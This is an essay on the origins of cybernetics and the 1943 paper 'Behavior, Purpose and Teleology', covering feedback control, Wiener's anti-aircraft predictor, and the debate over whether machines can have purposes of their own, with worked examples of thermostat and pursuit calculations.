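# Purpose and Negative Feedback in Cybernetics, and the Boundary Between Living Things and Machines

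## Feedback and the problem of purpose before 1943

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in a 1948 book, but it began with "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", a short paper he published in 1943 with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They proposed that behaviour is purposeful, in animals and machines alike, when it is continually corrected according to its distance from a goal. By this definition, a cat chasing a mouse and a torpedo homing in on a ship have purposes in the same sense. Philosophers, biologists and engineers have disagreed about the proposal ever since, largely over whether a machine can have a goal of its own or only serves the goals of the people who build and use it.

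"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) connected an old philosophical puzzle about purpose with devices, some of them ancient, that hold a speed, temperature or water level steady. The puzzle and the devices had long been separate subjects.

### Why scientists distrusted purpose

Teleology means explaining something by the end or goal it serves. According to von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), the German philosopher Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728. The practice is at least as old as Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of answer to the question of why a thing is as it is. For a bronze statue, the answer could be the bronze, the shape, the sculptor's work in casting it, or what the sculptor made it for. Later writers called these the material, formal, efficient and final causes. After Galileo and Newton, physicists were so successful in explaining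 things by efficient causes alone that they stopped using the others.

The objection to final causes is that they seem to come after their effects. A squirrel stores nuts in autumn so that it can eat in winter. If the eating explains the storing, a winter event seems to cause an autumn one, and scientists do not believe in backward causation. A worse difficulty is that the eating may never happen, because a hawk may kill the squirrel in November. Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science whom von Glasersfeld quotes, said that people equate teleology with a belief in future events as "active agents in their own realization", and he called that belief a superstition. Bertrand Russell, writing in 1946, was milder. He thought nobody could have known in advance whether scientists should ask what purpose an event served or what earlier circumstances caused it, but experience had shown that only the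 second question led to scientific knowledge. Because this judgment rests on experience, a good enough teleological explanation could in principle overturn it.

The obvious reply to the worry about time is that present wants, rather than future goals, cause actions. A man goes out to buy milk because he wants milk now. Von Glasersfeld says something similar about hunting for mislaid car keys, where past experience guides the search. This reply works well enough for people, but it does not explain a growing embryo unless one is willing to credit the embryo with wants. Among American psychologists of the early twentieth century, it was not much help with people either, because the stricter behaviourists would not accept a want as a scientific fact. Defenders of purpose lacked something that exists before the act, helps to cause it, relates to the goal, and is not a state of mind.

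### Organisms and artefacts

A second difficulty is whose purpose it is. A knife is for cutting only because somebody made it or uses it for that, which philosophers call extrinsic purpose. An oak seems different, because it grows, heals its wounds and makes acorns whether or not anyone has a use for oaks. A purpose that belongs to the thing itself is called intrinsic. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, a doctoral thesis on the history of the question, finds this contrast in both Aristotle and Immanuel Kant, though he notes that not every scholar reads Aristotle this way.

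Aristotle compared animals with artefacts to argue that an animal's matter cannot by itself explain how the animal comes to be. Bronze becomes a statue only through the movements of an artisan's hands and the goal that guides them, and he gave the male parent a similar role in producing an animal. Unlike an artefact's purpose, however, an animal's purpose came, in his view, from its own nature, its soul.

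Kant, in 1790, also compared organisms with artefacts, but he described the difference between them in terms of organisation. Both have an intricate order that one would not expect matter to form unaided, but organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, which no artefact that Kant knew of did. On his account, each part of an organism is both means and end for the others. A tree's leaves feed the trunk, for example, and the trunk carries water to the leaves. The wheels of a clock also work together, but they do not make or mend one another. How such order could arise is a different question from how some ordered things manage to pursue goals, though the two are easily confused. Many biologists came to think that Darwin had answered the first with natural selection, while a theory of feedback concerns the second.

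By the early twentieth century biologists had divided over how to explain purpose in living things. Vitalists held that a vital force or "entelechy", beyond physics and chemistry, directs the growth and conduct of living things towards ends. Mechanists held that physics and chemistry suffice, and that one explains an organism by taking it apart. The psychologist William McDougall, who thought mechanism and purpose incompatible, complained that the mechanists' view made a human being a complicated "penny-in-the-slot machine". In 1916 Howard Warren, a psychologist at Princeton, conceded in a passage that Nahas quotes that animals differ from every machine so far built. But he said an animal might still be a machine of a kind peculiar to itself, since nobody yet knew all that machines could do. If he was right, the dispute depended partly on which machines people had in mind.

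### How a feedback loop works

Feedback devices existed long before 1943. Cziko's history of them, *The Engineering of Purpose*, starts in the third century BC with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic of Alexandria. His water clock needed a steady flow, so the water in the vessel that fed it had to stay at a constant level. He used a float like the one in a modern toilet tank. When the water drops, the float drops with it and opens a valve; water comes in, the float rises, and the valve shuts.

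A thermostat shows the parts of a feedback loop more clearly. Its sensor, a thermometer, measures the room's temperature, and the dial sets a reference value, say 20 degrees. The thermostat compares the two, and the difference is the error. The error turns on the heating, which warms the room and changes the next thermometer reading, closing the loop. The feedback is negative because the heating reduces the error that triggered it. When a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker, the feedback is positive because each pass through the amplifier makes the sound louder, producing a howl.

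The most famous of these devices, the governor that James Watt fitted to the steam engine in 1788, has the same parts, though they are less obvious. Two metal balls hang from a shaft that the engine spins. They act as the sensor, swinging further out as the engine runs faster. A linkage narrows the steam valve as the balls swing out and widens it as they sink. The lengths of the rods and the adjustment of the linkage set the reference value by fixing how far the valve opens at each speed. Gravity performs the comparison by pulling against the outward swing, so there is no separate part for it. People built feedback loops long before anyone had the concept, and according to Mindell's *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), a history of control engineering between 1916 and 1945, Watt himself did not think of the governor as a feedback device.

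Mindell takes his title from George Philbrick, a wartime engineer who wrote in 1945 that in everyday tracking "the alignment error serves as datum for its own annihilation". Philbrick was describing feedback, in which the result of the last action helps to determine the next one. A clock lacks this feedback and runs through its movements in order whatever happens around it, so if it is slow at noon it will still be slow at one.

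The furnace's behavior can be explained without backward causation. It comes on because the thermometer now registers 17 degrees and the dial is set to 20, not because the room will be at 20 degrees in an hour. Both facts are in the present, and neither is a state of mind. The explanation holds even if somebody has left a window open and the room never reaches 20, because it depends on the dial's setting rather than the room's future temperature. This leaves open whether the setting counts as a goal and, if so, whose goal it is.

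A little arithmetic shows how much such a loop accomplishes and where it falls short. Suppose a room loses heat in proportion to the gap between its temperature T and the outside temperature O, and choose the unit so that each degree of gap costs one unit of heat an hour. Let the heater supply g units an hour for each degree of error, where the error is r − T and r is the reference value. (Most household thermostats only switch the furnace on and off, and the room drifts up and down within a narrow band. A heater with variable output makes the sums easier.) The temperature settles when loss and supply are equal:

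T − O = g(r − T)

which gives

T = (O + g r) / (1 + g)

If r is 20 and g is 9, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 degrees, when it is 0 degrees outside, and at 17 when it is −10 outside. Without the thermostat, a heater running constantly at the 18 units an hour it supplied on the milder day would still keep the room at 18 degrees when it is 0 outside, but the room would fall to 8 when it is −10. A ten-degree drop outdoors therefore lowers the room temperature by ten degrees under constant heating and by one degree under feedback. In general, the loop divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + g.

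The room still never reaches 20. It settles two degrees short on the milder day and three on the colder day, and the formula for the shortfall is (r − O)/(1 + g). The heater's output is proportional to the error, so some error must remain to keep the heater on and stop the room from cooling. A larger g shrinks the shortfall, and with g at 99 the room settles at 19.8 degrees on the milder day, but no finite g removes it. If corrections arrive late, a large g also makes them overshoot, and the temperature swings above and below the setting. Watt's governor has the same defect. Under a heavier load the valve must open wider, which requires the balls to hang lower, and they hang lower only if the engine runs a little slower. The governor is usually said to keep the speed constant, but it keeps it only nearly constant.

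A heater that also responds to past error can remove the remaining error. The controller keeps a running total of the error, hour by hour, and adds heat in proportion to that total. While the room is below 20 degrees, the total and the heating both grow. If the room overshoots, the error turns negative and the total falls. The total stays constant only when the error is zero, so if the room settles, it settles at exactly 20 degrees. The total then supplies all the heat, 20 units an hour on the milder day and 30 on the colder one. Engineers call this integral control. It assumes that the heater is large enough and that the loop settles.

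Feedback proved just as useful in electronics. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, was trying to design telephone amplifiers for undersea cables. Cziko recounts that the vacuum tubes would lose power year by year on the ocean floor, where nobody could service them. Black built amplifiers with far more amplification than the line needed and used negative feedback to remove most of it. The amplification that remained hardly changed as the tubes aged. Feedback divides the effect of ageing by one plus the loop gain, just as it does the effect of the weather outside the room.

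### Cannon's physiology

Physiology was the first of the three sources of the 1943 paper. Walter Cannon, who taught at Harvard, coined the term homeostasis for the way the body keeps conditions such as temperature within narrow limits. The body sweats when it is too warm, and shivers and burns fuel faster when it is too cold. Breathing adjusts the oxygen in the blood, and the heart and the width of the blood vessels adjust blood pressure. Rosenblueth worked in Cannon's department from 1930 until 1942 or 1943. Nahas reports that Cannon defended teleological reasoning in physiology in a 1945 book.

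Nahas doubts, with some reason, that the 1943 account of purpose is Cannon's homeostasis in general form, though some cyberneticists later told the story nearly that way. Homeostasis keeps an animal alive, whereas the early cyberneticists put little stress on self-maintenance, and when Rosenblueth wrote a chapter on homeostasis two decades later, he did not mention purpose. Cannon also had little interest in what animals do to the world around them. Cziko proposes a more modest and more plausible connection. If some nerves regulate conditions inside the body, one might suppose that the nerves to the limbs regulate the animal's dealings with things outside it. Wiener made that supposition, and Cannon provided a large stock of well-studied examples of regulation in living bodies.

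### Behaviourists who kept purpose

The idea that purpose is a kind of behaviour came from philosophers and psychologists. John B. Watson, the best-known behaviourist, wanted to reduce conduct to reflexes. A looser group, whom Nahas calls purposive behaviourists, agreed that psychologists should study conduct rather than introspective reports, but thought purpose could be observed in the conduct of the whole animal. Edwin Holt at Harvard illustrated this view in 1915 with an imaginary swimming creature. If the creature has one light-sensitive spot that works a fin on the opposite side of its body, light makes it turn. If it also has a second spot and fin, arranged the other way round, turning too far in one direction activates the other fin, so the creature swims towards the light. Describing what it is doing now requires mentioning the light, and this reference to an object is what Holt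 meant by purpose. He had no vocabulary of feedback, but the difference in light between the two spots serves as the error signal.

Holt's colleague Ralph Barton Perry came closer still in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), where he set out to find what distinguishes purpose from a mere tendency towards some end state. A body that slows to a stop tends towards rest, but the moment of rest has no special part in determining the motion before it. A candle flame bent by a gust returns to its old shape afterwards because the original causes resume, not because the flame has done anything against the gust. A house with a furnace and a thermostat is different, because a mechanism works against the disturbance. Perry put the thermostat in the same class as the steam governor, coughing, healing and the search for food. He called this class complementary adjustment and wrote it as E + R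 = C, meaning that the action of the environment and the response to it add up to something constant. This is a slight idealisation, since when the weather turns ten degrees colder the heater makes up only nine. Perry considered it "accidental" that human beings had designed the thermostat, because a mechanism of that sort might have originated in nature.

Perry did not call the heating plant's behaviour purposive. He argued that, given the law of the mechanism, the response occurs because of the stimulus. The furnace fires because the room has cooled, not because firing will restore the temperature. A response happens for the sake of a result only if it occurs when it leads to that result and does not occur otherwise. He therefore preferred to keep the word "purpose" for behaviour that an animal can modify, and in later articles he looked for purpose in learning, where an animal tries one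 thing after another and adopts what succeeds. Learning needs no backward causation either, since the successes that shape a habit lie in the past. He did not think the choice of word mattered greatly, and he allowed that it would not be nonsense to call the temperature on the dial good, since the heating plant tends to maintain it.

Warren raised a different objection at about the same time, that self-regulating machines are purposive only insofar as someone has given them a purpose. So both the comparison between thermostats and animals and the objection that a thermostat's purpose comes from outside it were in print a quarter of a century before the 1943 paper.

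How much of this reached Wiener is uncertain. He attended courses by Holt and Perry at Harvard between 1911 and 1913 and later corresponded with Perry, but Nahas, who argues for the connection, calls the evidence for it limited and circumstantial. Wiener's own remarks are mixed. In a 1942 letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he described behaviourism as an established method but complained that no behaviourist had really understood what behaviour could do.

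### The anti-aircraft predictor

The third source was a weapon that did not work. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under air attack, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). He worked on the problem of aiming anti-aircraft guns. A heavy shell needed up to about 20 seconds to reach a bomber, so the gunner had to aim at where the bomber would be by then.

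In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, his final report on the project, Wiener (1942) described how he first tried circuits that projected the plane's path forward. Circuits that predicted a straight course well overshot enormously at every turn, and when he made them steadier, they hardly predicted at all. He concluded that any predictor had to be a compromise between accuracy and stability, and he used statistics to look for the best one. From the record of a flight, he calculated how closely the plane's movement at one moment correlated with its movement some seconds earlier. He then used these correlations to weight recent positions so that the average squared error of the prediction would be as small as possible.

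Bigelow, who joined as engineer, built an apparatus to supply test data. A spot of light moved across a wall, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot, using a control that had a false feel and governed the second spot's speed instead of its position. The task was deliberately too hard. With weights from earlier runs, the apparatus predicted the operator's wavering track to what Wiener called a very significant degree.

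The method worked less well on real aircraft. Wiener tested it on two flights that the Anti-Aircraft Board had recorded, courses 303 and 304, predicting 20 seconds ahead and counting any burst within 40 yards as a hit. He compared it with a simple rule that drew a line from the plane's position ten seconds earlier to its current position and extended it forward by twice its length. On course 303, from which he had derived his weights, the statistical method scored 43 hits and the simple rule 41. On course 304, the statistical method scored 48 and the simple rule 53. A fuller version in January 1943, which used data from both flights, scored 23 hits on course 303 and 49 on course 304, compared with 22 and 55 for the simple rule. Wiener reported that his methods gave no practical improvement. He thought the main reason was that a plane has a considerable chance of changing its pattern of flight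 during the 20 seconds that the shell is in the air.

Peter Galison explains why the project still mattered to Wiener in Najafi and Galison (2003), an interview also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*. He says that the device never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, but that officials who saw it found even that uncanny, as though the machine had detected the pilot's intention. Since nobody on the ground could question the pilot, Wiener treated pilot and plane as a single servomechanism, a machine that steers its output by negative feedback, and later treated his own side's gunner the same way. The device's performance is weak evidence about intention. Over 20 seconds the statistical model of the pilot predicted no better than a straight line, and astronomers predict planets far better than that without supposing that planets intend anything. Galison answers the point about predicting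 nature by saying that Wiener never treated every prediction as an intention, but held that a good enough predictive machine could reproduce all there is to intention. The hit counts are not evidence for or against that claim.

Wiener tended to present feedback engineering as newer than it was. Mindell observes that he seldom cited any work on feedback between James Clerk Maxwell's paper on governors in the 1860s and the end of the Second World War, although the Navy's contractors, the Sperry company, Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all developed the subject between the wars. Sperry's engineers already thought of the human operator as a "human servomechanism". Wiener's work made up two of about eighty control projects under the same wartime committee. Accordingly, Pickering argues in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the new element in 1943 was the breadth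 of the claim, which covered steam governors, household thermostats, animals and intentional human action.

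## The 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a seven-page paper with no experiments or equations, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classified behaviour by repeatedly dividing one class in two. Behaviour is passive or active, active behaviour is random or purposeful, purposeful behaviour has feedback or lacks it, and behaviour with feedback either involves prediction or does not. They used "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour with feedback, so a thing can have a purpose without being teleological. The usual summary, that purpose is negative feedback, omits this distinction, and many of the paper's problems are closely related to it.

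### Studying a thing from outside

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" begins by distinguishing two ways of studying an object, the behaviouristic and the functional. For an object considered apart from its surroundings, output is any change it produces in them, and input is any outside event that modifies it. The behaviouristic method studies how output relates to input and leaves out whatever lies between. The functional method studies the object's structure and organisation, and treats its relations with its surroundings as incidental. "Functional" here does not refer to what a thing is for. An investigator using the behaviouristic method on a thermostat would record the weather, the room's temperature and the firing of the furnace without opening the case.

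The method appealed to people who wanted to compare animals with machines, because different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. Rosenblueth and Wiener made this point explicitly in a 1945 paper that Nahas quotes. The method also suited Wiener's war work, because nobody could examine the internal workings of an enemy pilot.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings that an observer could detect from outside. By this definition, a stone warming in the sun is behaving. Because so broad a term is useful only if behaviour is divided into kinds, the paper classifies it, first by the source of its energy. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. It may have taken in that energy earlier, but the input does not drive the output directly. A thrown object is passive because its energy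 comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive because it steers but draws its energy from the air.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides only active behaviour into purposeful and random. A vulture soaring towards a carcass therefore does not count as purposeful, because the moving air supplies the energy, while the same vulture flapping towards it does. Where a thing gets its energy is a poor guide to whether it has an aim. Rosenblueth and Wiener allowed for passive purposeful behaviour when they revised the scheme in 1950.

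### Goals, and four machines

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines active behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object has a "definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. For a homing torpedo, the other object is a ship and the correlation is contact; for a cat hunting a mouse, the other object is the mouse.

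The definition fits a chase better than a thermostat, which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow never mentioned. A room at 20 degrees is in no obvious correlation with another object, and the condition is not final, since the thermostat has to keep working to maintain it. Towards the end of the paper, they defined error as the difference between the object's present state and the final state that one interprets as its purpose, which suits regulation better. If the dial setting counts as the final state, the thermostat's behaviour is purposeful, and so is most of the bodily regulation that Cannon described.

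"Correlation" is also vague. If any definite relation in space counts, the definition is far too broad. It would include a forest fire that burns itself out along a river bank, since the fire releases its own energy and ends in a definite spatial relation to the river.

Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected as untenable the view that all machines are purposeful, which presumably rested on the fact that people make every machine for a reason. They gave three counterexamples. A roulette wheel's makers design it specifically to favour no result. A clock's makers design it with a purpose, and it runs in an orderly way, but its hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random, so reaching a goal is not part of the gun's own performance. However, they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful"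 and said that engineers had coined the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

In *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, von Glasersfeld argues that these examples confuse two sorts of purpose, a distinction he takes from the cybernetician Gordon Pask. One is the purpose a designer prescribes for an object, as when somebody tired of buying matches designs a lighter to light cigarettes. The other is the purpose an observer ascribes to it. Archaeologists who dig up an unknown object and find that it makes a flame may describe that as its purpose, whatever its makers intended. Von Glasersfeld objects that a roulette table does have a purpose, since its owners want random numbers and would consider it a costly failure if it did not produce them.

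He is right about the owners, but the complaint is a little unfair. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says that the roulette wheel was designed for purposelessness, which implies that its designers had a purpose, and it openly says that the clock was designed with one. The 1943 test is whether the machine's own movement is directed toward a particular condition. The torpedo passes this test and the roulette wheel and the clock fail it, regardless of what anyone wanted from them.

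The word "intrinsic" causes more serious trouble, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not use it in the sense that applies to an oak. In the 1943 paper, it means that goal-seeking shows in the machine's own performance, and a torpedo can meet that condition even if a navy chooses all its targets. Nahas says this usage makes it unclear what "extrinsic" purpose would contrast with. The gun's purpose can supply a contrast, but it differs from Aristotle's or Kant's, and the paper contains no argument that gets from one to the other. The philosopher Hans Jonas later accused the cyberneticians of confusing serving a purpose with carrying one out.

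### "May be interpreted"

A willing enough observer can interpret almost any behaviour as directed toward a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the phrase "may be interpreted" might seem too vague to be useful, and on the next page they described their own definition as "operationally largely meaningless", presumably meaning that it gives an observer no procedure for telling purposeful behaviour from other behaviour. They kept the concept of purpose because they still thought it useful.

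Their defence rested on voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but does not choose which muscles contract, how far or in what order; these follow automatically. The purpose of a voluntary act is therefore "a physiological fact", they said, and not an arbitrary interpretation. They conjectured that physiologists had had so little success in explaining voluntary movement because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain sets off the outgoing pathways to the muscles without setting off a purpose.

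This is a strange defence from people who had just said they would look only at inputs and outputs. Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, an online commentary on the paper, argues that they had to shift from observing behaviour to explaining inner function to bring purpose into focus. The criticism seems correct. Neither what a person selects before moving nor the awareness of selecting it is an output. The brain-stimulation example makes the problem worse, because an arm could in principle trace the same path whether an experimenter or its owner set it moving. The difference that the 1943 paper relies on would then be entirely internal.

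They could have answered within their own method by putting an obstacle in front of each arm. The owner's arm would go round it, and the other would probably push against it. An observer can learn this by changing the input and watching the output, without asking what anybody is aware of. But then the observer is identifying the purpose by how the arm corrects for a disturbance, and the argument no longer depends on voluntariness.

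American psychologists had faced a similar difficulty in the 1920s. Edward Tolman, who like Wiener had taken courses with Holt and Perry, at first identified purpose with a feature of behaviour itself. His student Zing-Yang Kuo accused him of inferring it from behaviour instead. According to Nahas, Tolman soon conceded this and maintained only that the inference was objective. The 1943 paper contains both positions. Its phrase "may be interpreted" suggests that an observer infers purpose, but "physiological fact" suggests that purpose is there whether or not anyone infers it.

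### Purpose without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues noted that engineers used "feedback" in two senses. In the broad sense, some of a machine's output energy returns as input. Their example was the amplifier, whose feedback they called positive because the returning part adds to the signal. (This was at best a simplification, since Black's telephone amplifiers used negative feedback.) In the narrow sense, which they adopted, an object's margin of error with respect to a goal controls its behaviour, and signals from the goal limit output that would otherwise overshoot it.

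Some purposeful behaviour does not use continuous feedback. A snake strikes at a frog, or a frog at a fly, so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from eye to brain to muscle in time to alter the movement. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also mentions a machine set to hit a luminous object although the machine itself is insensitive to light. The paper describes continuous feedback as more effective, especially when the goal moves, but such feedback can also go wrong. With too little damping, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The paper compares this with the swinging hand of a patient whose cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, is diseased.

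"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" states just before these examples that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back," which appears to rule out the purposeful behaviour without feedback that they illustrate. It reasons that an object needs signals from a goal at some time if it is to reach it. Nahas reconciles the two statements by supposing that the paper uses "feedback" in a weaker and a stronger sense. On this reading, purposeful behaviour needs only the weaker kind, such as the signal from the frog that sets off the snake's strike. Teleological behaviour needs the stronger kind, in which signals continue throughout.

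That accommodates the snake but conflicts with the paper's own narrow definition of feedback, because a signal that only starts a movement carries no information about how the movement is going. A starting pistol, for example, does not give a sprinter feedback. One might instead treat the whole hunt as the act. The snake turns until it faces the frog, strikes, and perhaps strikes again if it misses, so it corrects itself between strikes but not during one. Whether the behaviour has feedback then depends on how much of it the observer chooses to consider.

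Neither repair helps with the machine that is insensitive to light, because the person who set it received the signal from the target and the machine never does. The machine is also hard to distinguish from an aimed gun. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denies that a gun has a goal of its own because it can be fired at random, but this machine can be set at random too, so either both are purposeful or neither is. It would have been simplest to exclude the machine and require that the thing that acts receive signals from the goal.

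Even the phrase "signals from the goal" is imprecise. The torpedo receives light or sound from the ship, but under the 1943 definition the goal is contact with the ship rather than the ship itself, and contact that has not happened yet cannot send signals. Von Glasersfeld follows William Powers, who wrote on feedback and behaviour, in placing the goal inside the device, as its reference value. For a torpedo, this might be a bearing of zero, with the target dead ahead.

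This is a better account of a feedback loop than the one in the 1943 paper, but it places the goal inside the system, which the behaviouristic method does not examine. An outside observer can still estimate the reference value, but it may differ from the value at which the system settles. The heater in the earlier example held the room at 18 degrees with its dial at 20. To find the setting of 20, the observer would have to warm the room by other means and note the temperature at which the heater's output fell to zero.

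### Amoeba, bloodhound, cat and stone

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, and Rosenblueth and colleagues knew of no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. In their view, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because scent gives it only spatial information (a stronger smell means a nearer source), and prediction also requires information about time. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which they called first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. They ranked slings and bows higher still, but did not explain how they counted the orders. By the same reckoning, an anti-aircraft gunner faces a second-order problem, because the paths of both the plane and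 the shell have to be predicted.

A small calculation shows what the cat gains. Suppose the mouse is d metres away and runs at speed v, at right angles to the line between them, while the cat runs at a faster speed c. A cat that always heads for the mouse's present position runs along a curve and catches it after

d c / (c² − v²)

seconds. A cat that runs straight to the meeting point needs only

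d / √(c² − v²)

seconds. With the mouse 20 metres away and running at 3 metres a second, and the cat at 5, the times are 6.25 seconds and 5 seconds. Feedback without prediction still catches the mouse, but later.

This division suits the behaviouristic method because the two cats leave different tracks, one curved and one straight. But an observer cannot tell from the tracks how the second cat chose its path. If it merely kept the mouse on the same compass bearing as it ran, it would take the same straight line without estimating where the mouse was going to be. "Predictive" in the 1943 sense therefore has to describe only the path, although readers may take it to mean more.

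Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog does not permit third- or fourth-order prediction. They suggested that humans may be capable of quite high orders, which might account for part of the gap between people and other mammals. They offered no measurements. Their suggestion concerns internal organisation, so it belongs to the functional method, which they plainly thought could be used alongside the behaviouristic one.

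### "Independent of causality"

Rosenblueth and colleagues make their most puzzling statement in the paper's closing pages, where they say that purposefulness as they define it is "quite independent of causality, initial or final". They thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people defined it to imply a cause later than its effect. In their view, scientists had rightly rejected such causes but had unfortunately discarded purpose as well. They proposed studying purpose separately from causality. Teleology in this new sense is compatible with determinism, since behaviour with feedback can be just as deterministic as behaviour without it. The paper ends by describing causality as a one-way functional relationship, whereas teleology is concerned with behaviour.

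Nahas considers three readings of this statement. One is that it contrasts one-way causation with the circular causation of a feedback loop. Nahas cites Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, for the view that circular causation lets one avoid backward causation. But the statement covers purposeful behaviour in general, including the snake's strike, which need not involve a feedback loop.

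Or they may have meant that talk of purpose describes behaviour without explaining it, as the biologist Colin Pittendrigh and others held some years later. Nahas finds this more compelling, but prefers a reading on which cause and purpose belong to different methods. One finds causes by studying a thing's insides, and purposes by studying how it interacts with its surroundings. On this reading, anyone who worries that a goal must cause its own means has confused the two methods.

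The final sentence of the paper does favour that reading. The position is doubtful, though, because the behaviouristic method already relies on causal concepts. An output is a change that the object produces, an input is an event that modifies the object, and in behaviour with feedback, the error controls what the object does. Picking out the furnace's output from everything else going on in a room takes some causal knowledge. A weaker claim is still defensible, that one can often recognise purposeful behaviour without knowing the mechanism. But explaining the behaviour still requires mentioning causes, namely the setting and the reading.

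### Organisms and machines compared

Rosenblueth and colleagues said they adopted the classification partly because it applies to both animals and machines. The broad classes of behaviour are the same in both, they said, though some narrow ones occur only in one. No machine in 1943 could write a Sanskrit–Mandarin dictionary, though that is no longer a safe example, and no known organism rolls on wheels. They rejected the idea that engineers merely copy living things, and asked the reader to imagine locomotives built with legs. Machines could already do things that no human body can, such as put out an electric current, as some fish do, or transmit radio waves, which no known animal does.

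Organisms and machines differ deeply on the inside. Organisms consist largely of colloids, with large, complex protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal. Electric currents are carried mainly by electrons in machines and usually by ions in organisms. Machines get their flexibility from speed, whereas organisms get it from many parts working at once. The fastest nerve fibres carry about a thousand impulses a second, but a machine could readily manage a million. A television receiver of the time scanned its picture point by point, about 20 million times a second, like an eye with a single receptor. The human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods working in parallel, so each would need to signal only once every six seconds to match the scanner.

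Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow expected an engineer building a robot that behaved like an animal to use metal parts and vacuum tubes. They thought the robot would be quick and strong but have only rudimentary learning and memory. They suggested that later engineers might build with proteins, and wrote that the ultimate model of a cat is another cat, whether born or synthesised in a laboratory.

These differences in material do not affect the main comparison because, as Nahas explains, it is an analogy of proportion, which compares relations. The torpedo is to the ship as the cat is to the mouse. The torpedo does not have to resemble a cat in any other way, and the analogy does not justify inferring further resemblances, such as hunger.

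Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went beyond the analogy when they wrote that no qualitative difference between organisms and machines had appeared so far. Whether the same methods of study would always suit both depended, they said, on whether any such difference existed. The "so far" is properly cautious, but no machine of 1943 could grow, repair itself or reproduce, as the organisms in Kant's examples do. These activities count as behaviour under the paper's definition, since anyone can observe them from outside. The three men would presumably have grouped them with writing a dictionary and rolling on wheels, as narrow classes of behaviour found only in organisms or only in machines. But they gave no rule for telling a narrow class from a qualitative difference, so their claim is difficult to test.

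### What a definition can establish

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that their divisions were a choice. Each division singles out one interesting feature and groups together everything that lacks it. They listed other ways to classify behaviour, such as by whether output is proportional to input. They also acknowledged that they had narrowed the meaning of "teleological" to make it precise. A homing torpedo is teleological because it fits this narrower definition, not because of any discovery about torpedoes.

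The 1943 definition does not settle how much of what people associate with a cat's purposes also applies to error correction in a torpedo. Defining a fish as an animal that lives in the sea and swims raises a similar problem, because whales would then be fish. A zoologist could not call that definition false, but could point out that whales breathe air and suckle their young, so little else we know about fish applies to them. Heylighen lists feedback as one of several marks by which writers have tried to define goal-directedness, along with persistence and equifinality, which means reaching the same end from different starting points.

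McDougall had thought mechanism and purpose incompatible. The 1943 paper's coherent description of a mechanism that seeks a goal, with no vital force and no future cause, is enough to refute him if homing on a ship is the kind of thing he meant by purpose. He could reply that it is not. The disagreement would then be about what purpose is, and the paper offers little on that question beyond the appeal to voluntary action.

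Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics had attacked the 1943 paper's black-box assumptions and its use of the word "teleological", but that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition, and it needed closer examination. If the error controls the behaviour, then the behaviour depends on the error, and a record of inputs and outputs may not show that dependence. A film of a torpedo striking an anchored ship is consistent with either a homing mechanism or good aim. To find out which, one has to move the ship while the torpedo is running and see whether the torpedo turns.

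## Wiener's case against the taboo on comparing living beings with machines

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener listed three comparisons that he thought respectable people were afraid to make. Discussing God and man together counted as blasphemy. Treating man on the same basis as the lower animals counted as an offense against human dignity, as the early Darwinians found. Even among scientists, he wrote, nobody could mention living beings and machines "in the same breath".

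Wiener thought three beliefs protected this last ban. The first is that living beings are alive in all their parts, whereas machines consist of metal and other unorganised material, with no fine structure that matters to their purpose. The second is that physics takes no account of purpose. The third is that life was something totally new when it emerged. He added that anyone who observed all the taboos could expect a great reputation for soundness but would contribute very little to knowledge.

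Wiener named nobody who held these beliefs, and the taboo was probably weaker than he made it sound. In the preface he added to *Cybernetics* (1948) in 1961, he worried that readers would find the book trite because its ideas had become so familiar to engineers and biologists. Descartes was also an awkward choice as a guardian of human dignity, because he set man apart from the animals by classing the animals with machines, as Wiener himself had explained in 1948. Still, Wiener did meet resistance from philosophers and biochemists, who told him in person that any analogy between life and the nonliving was superficial.

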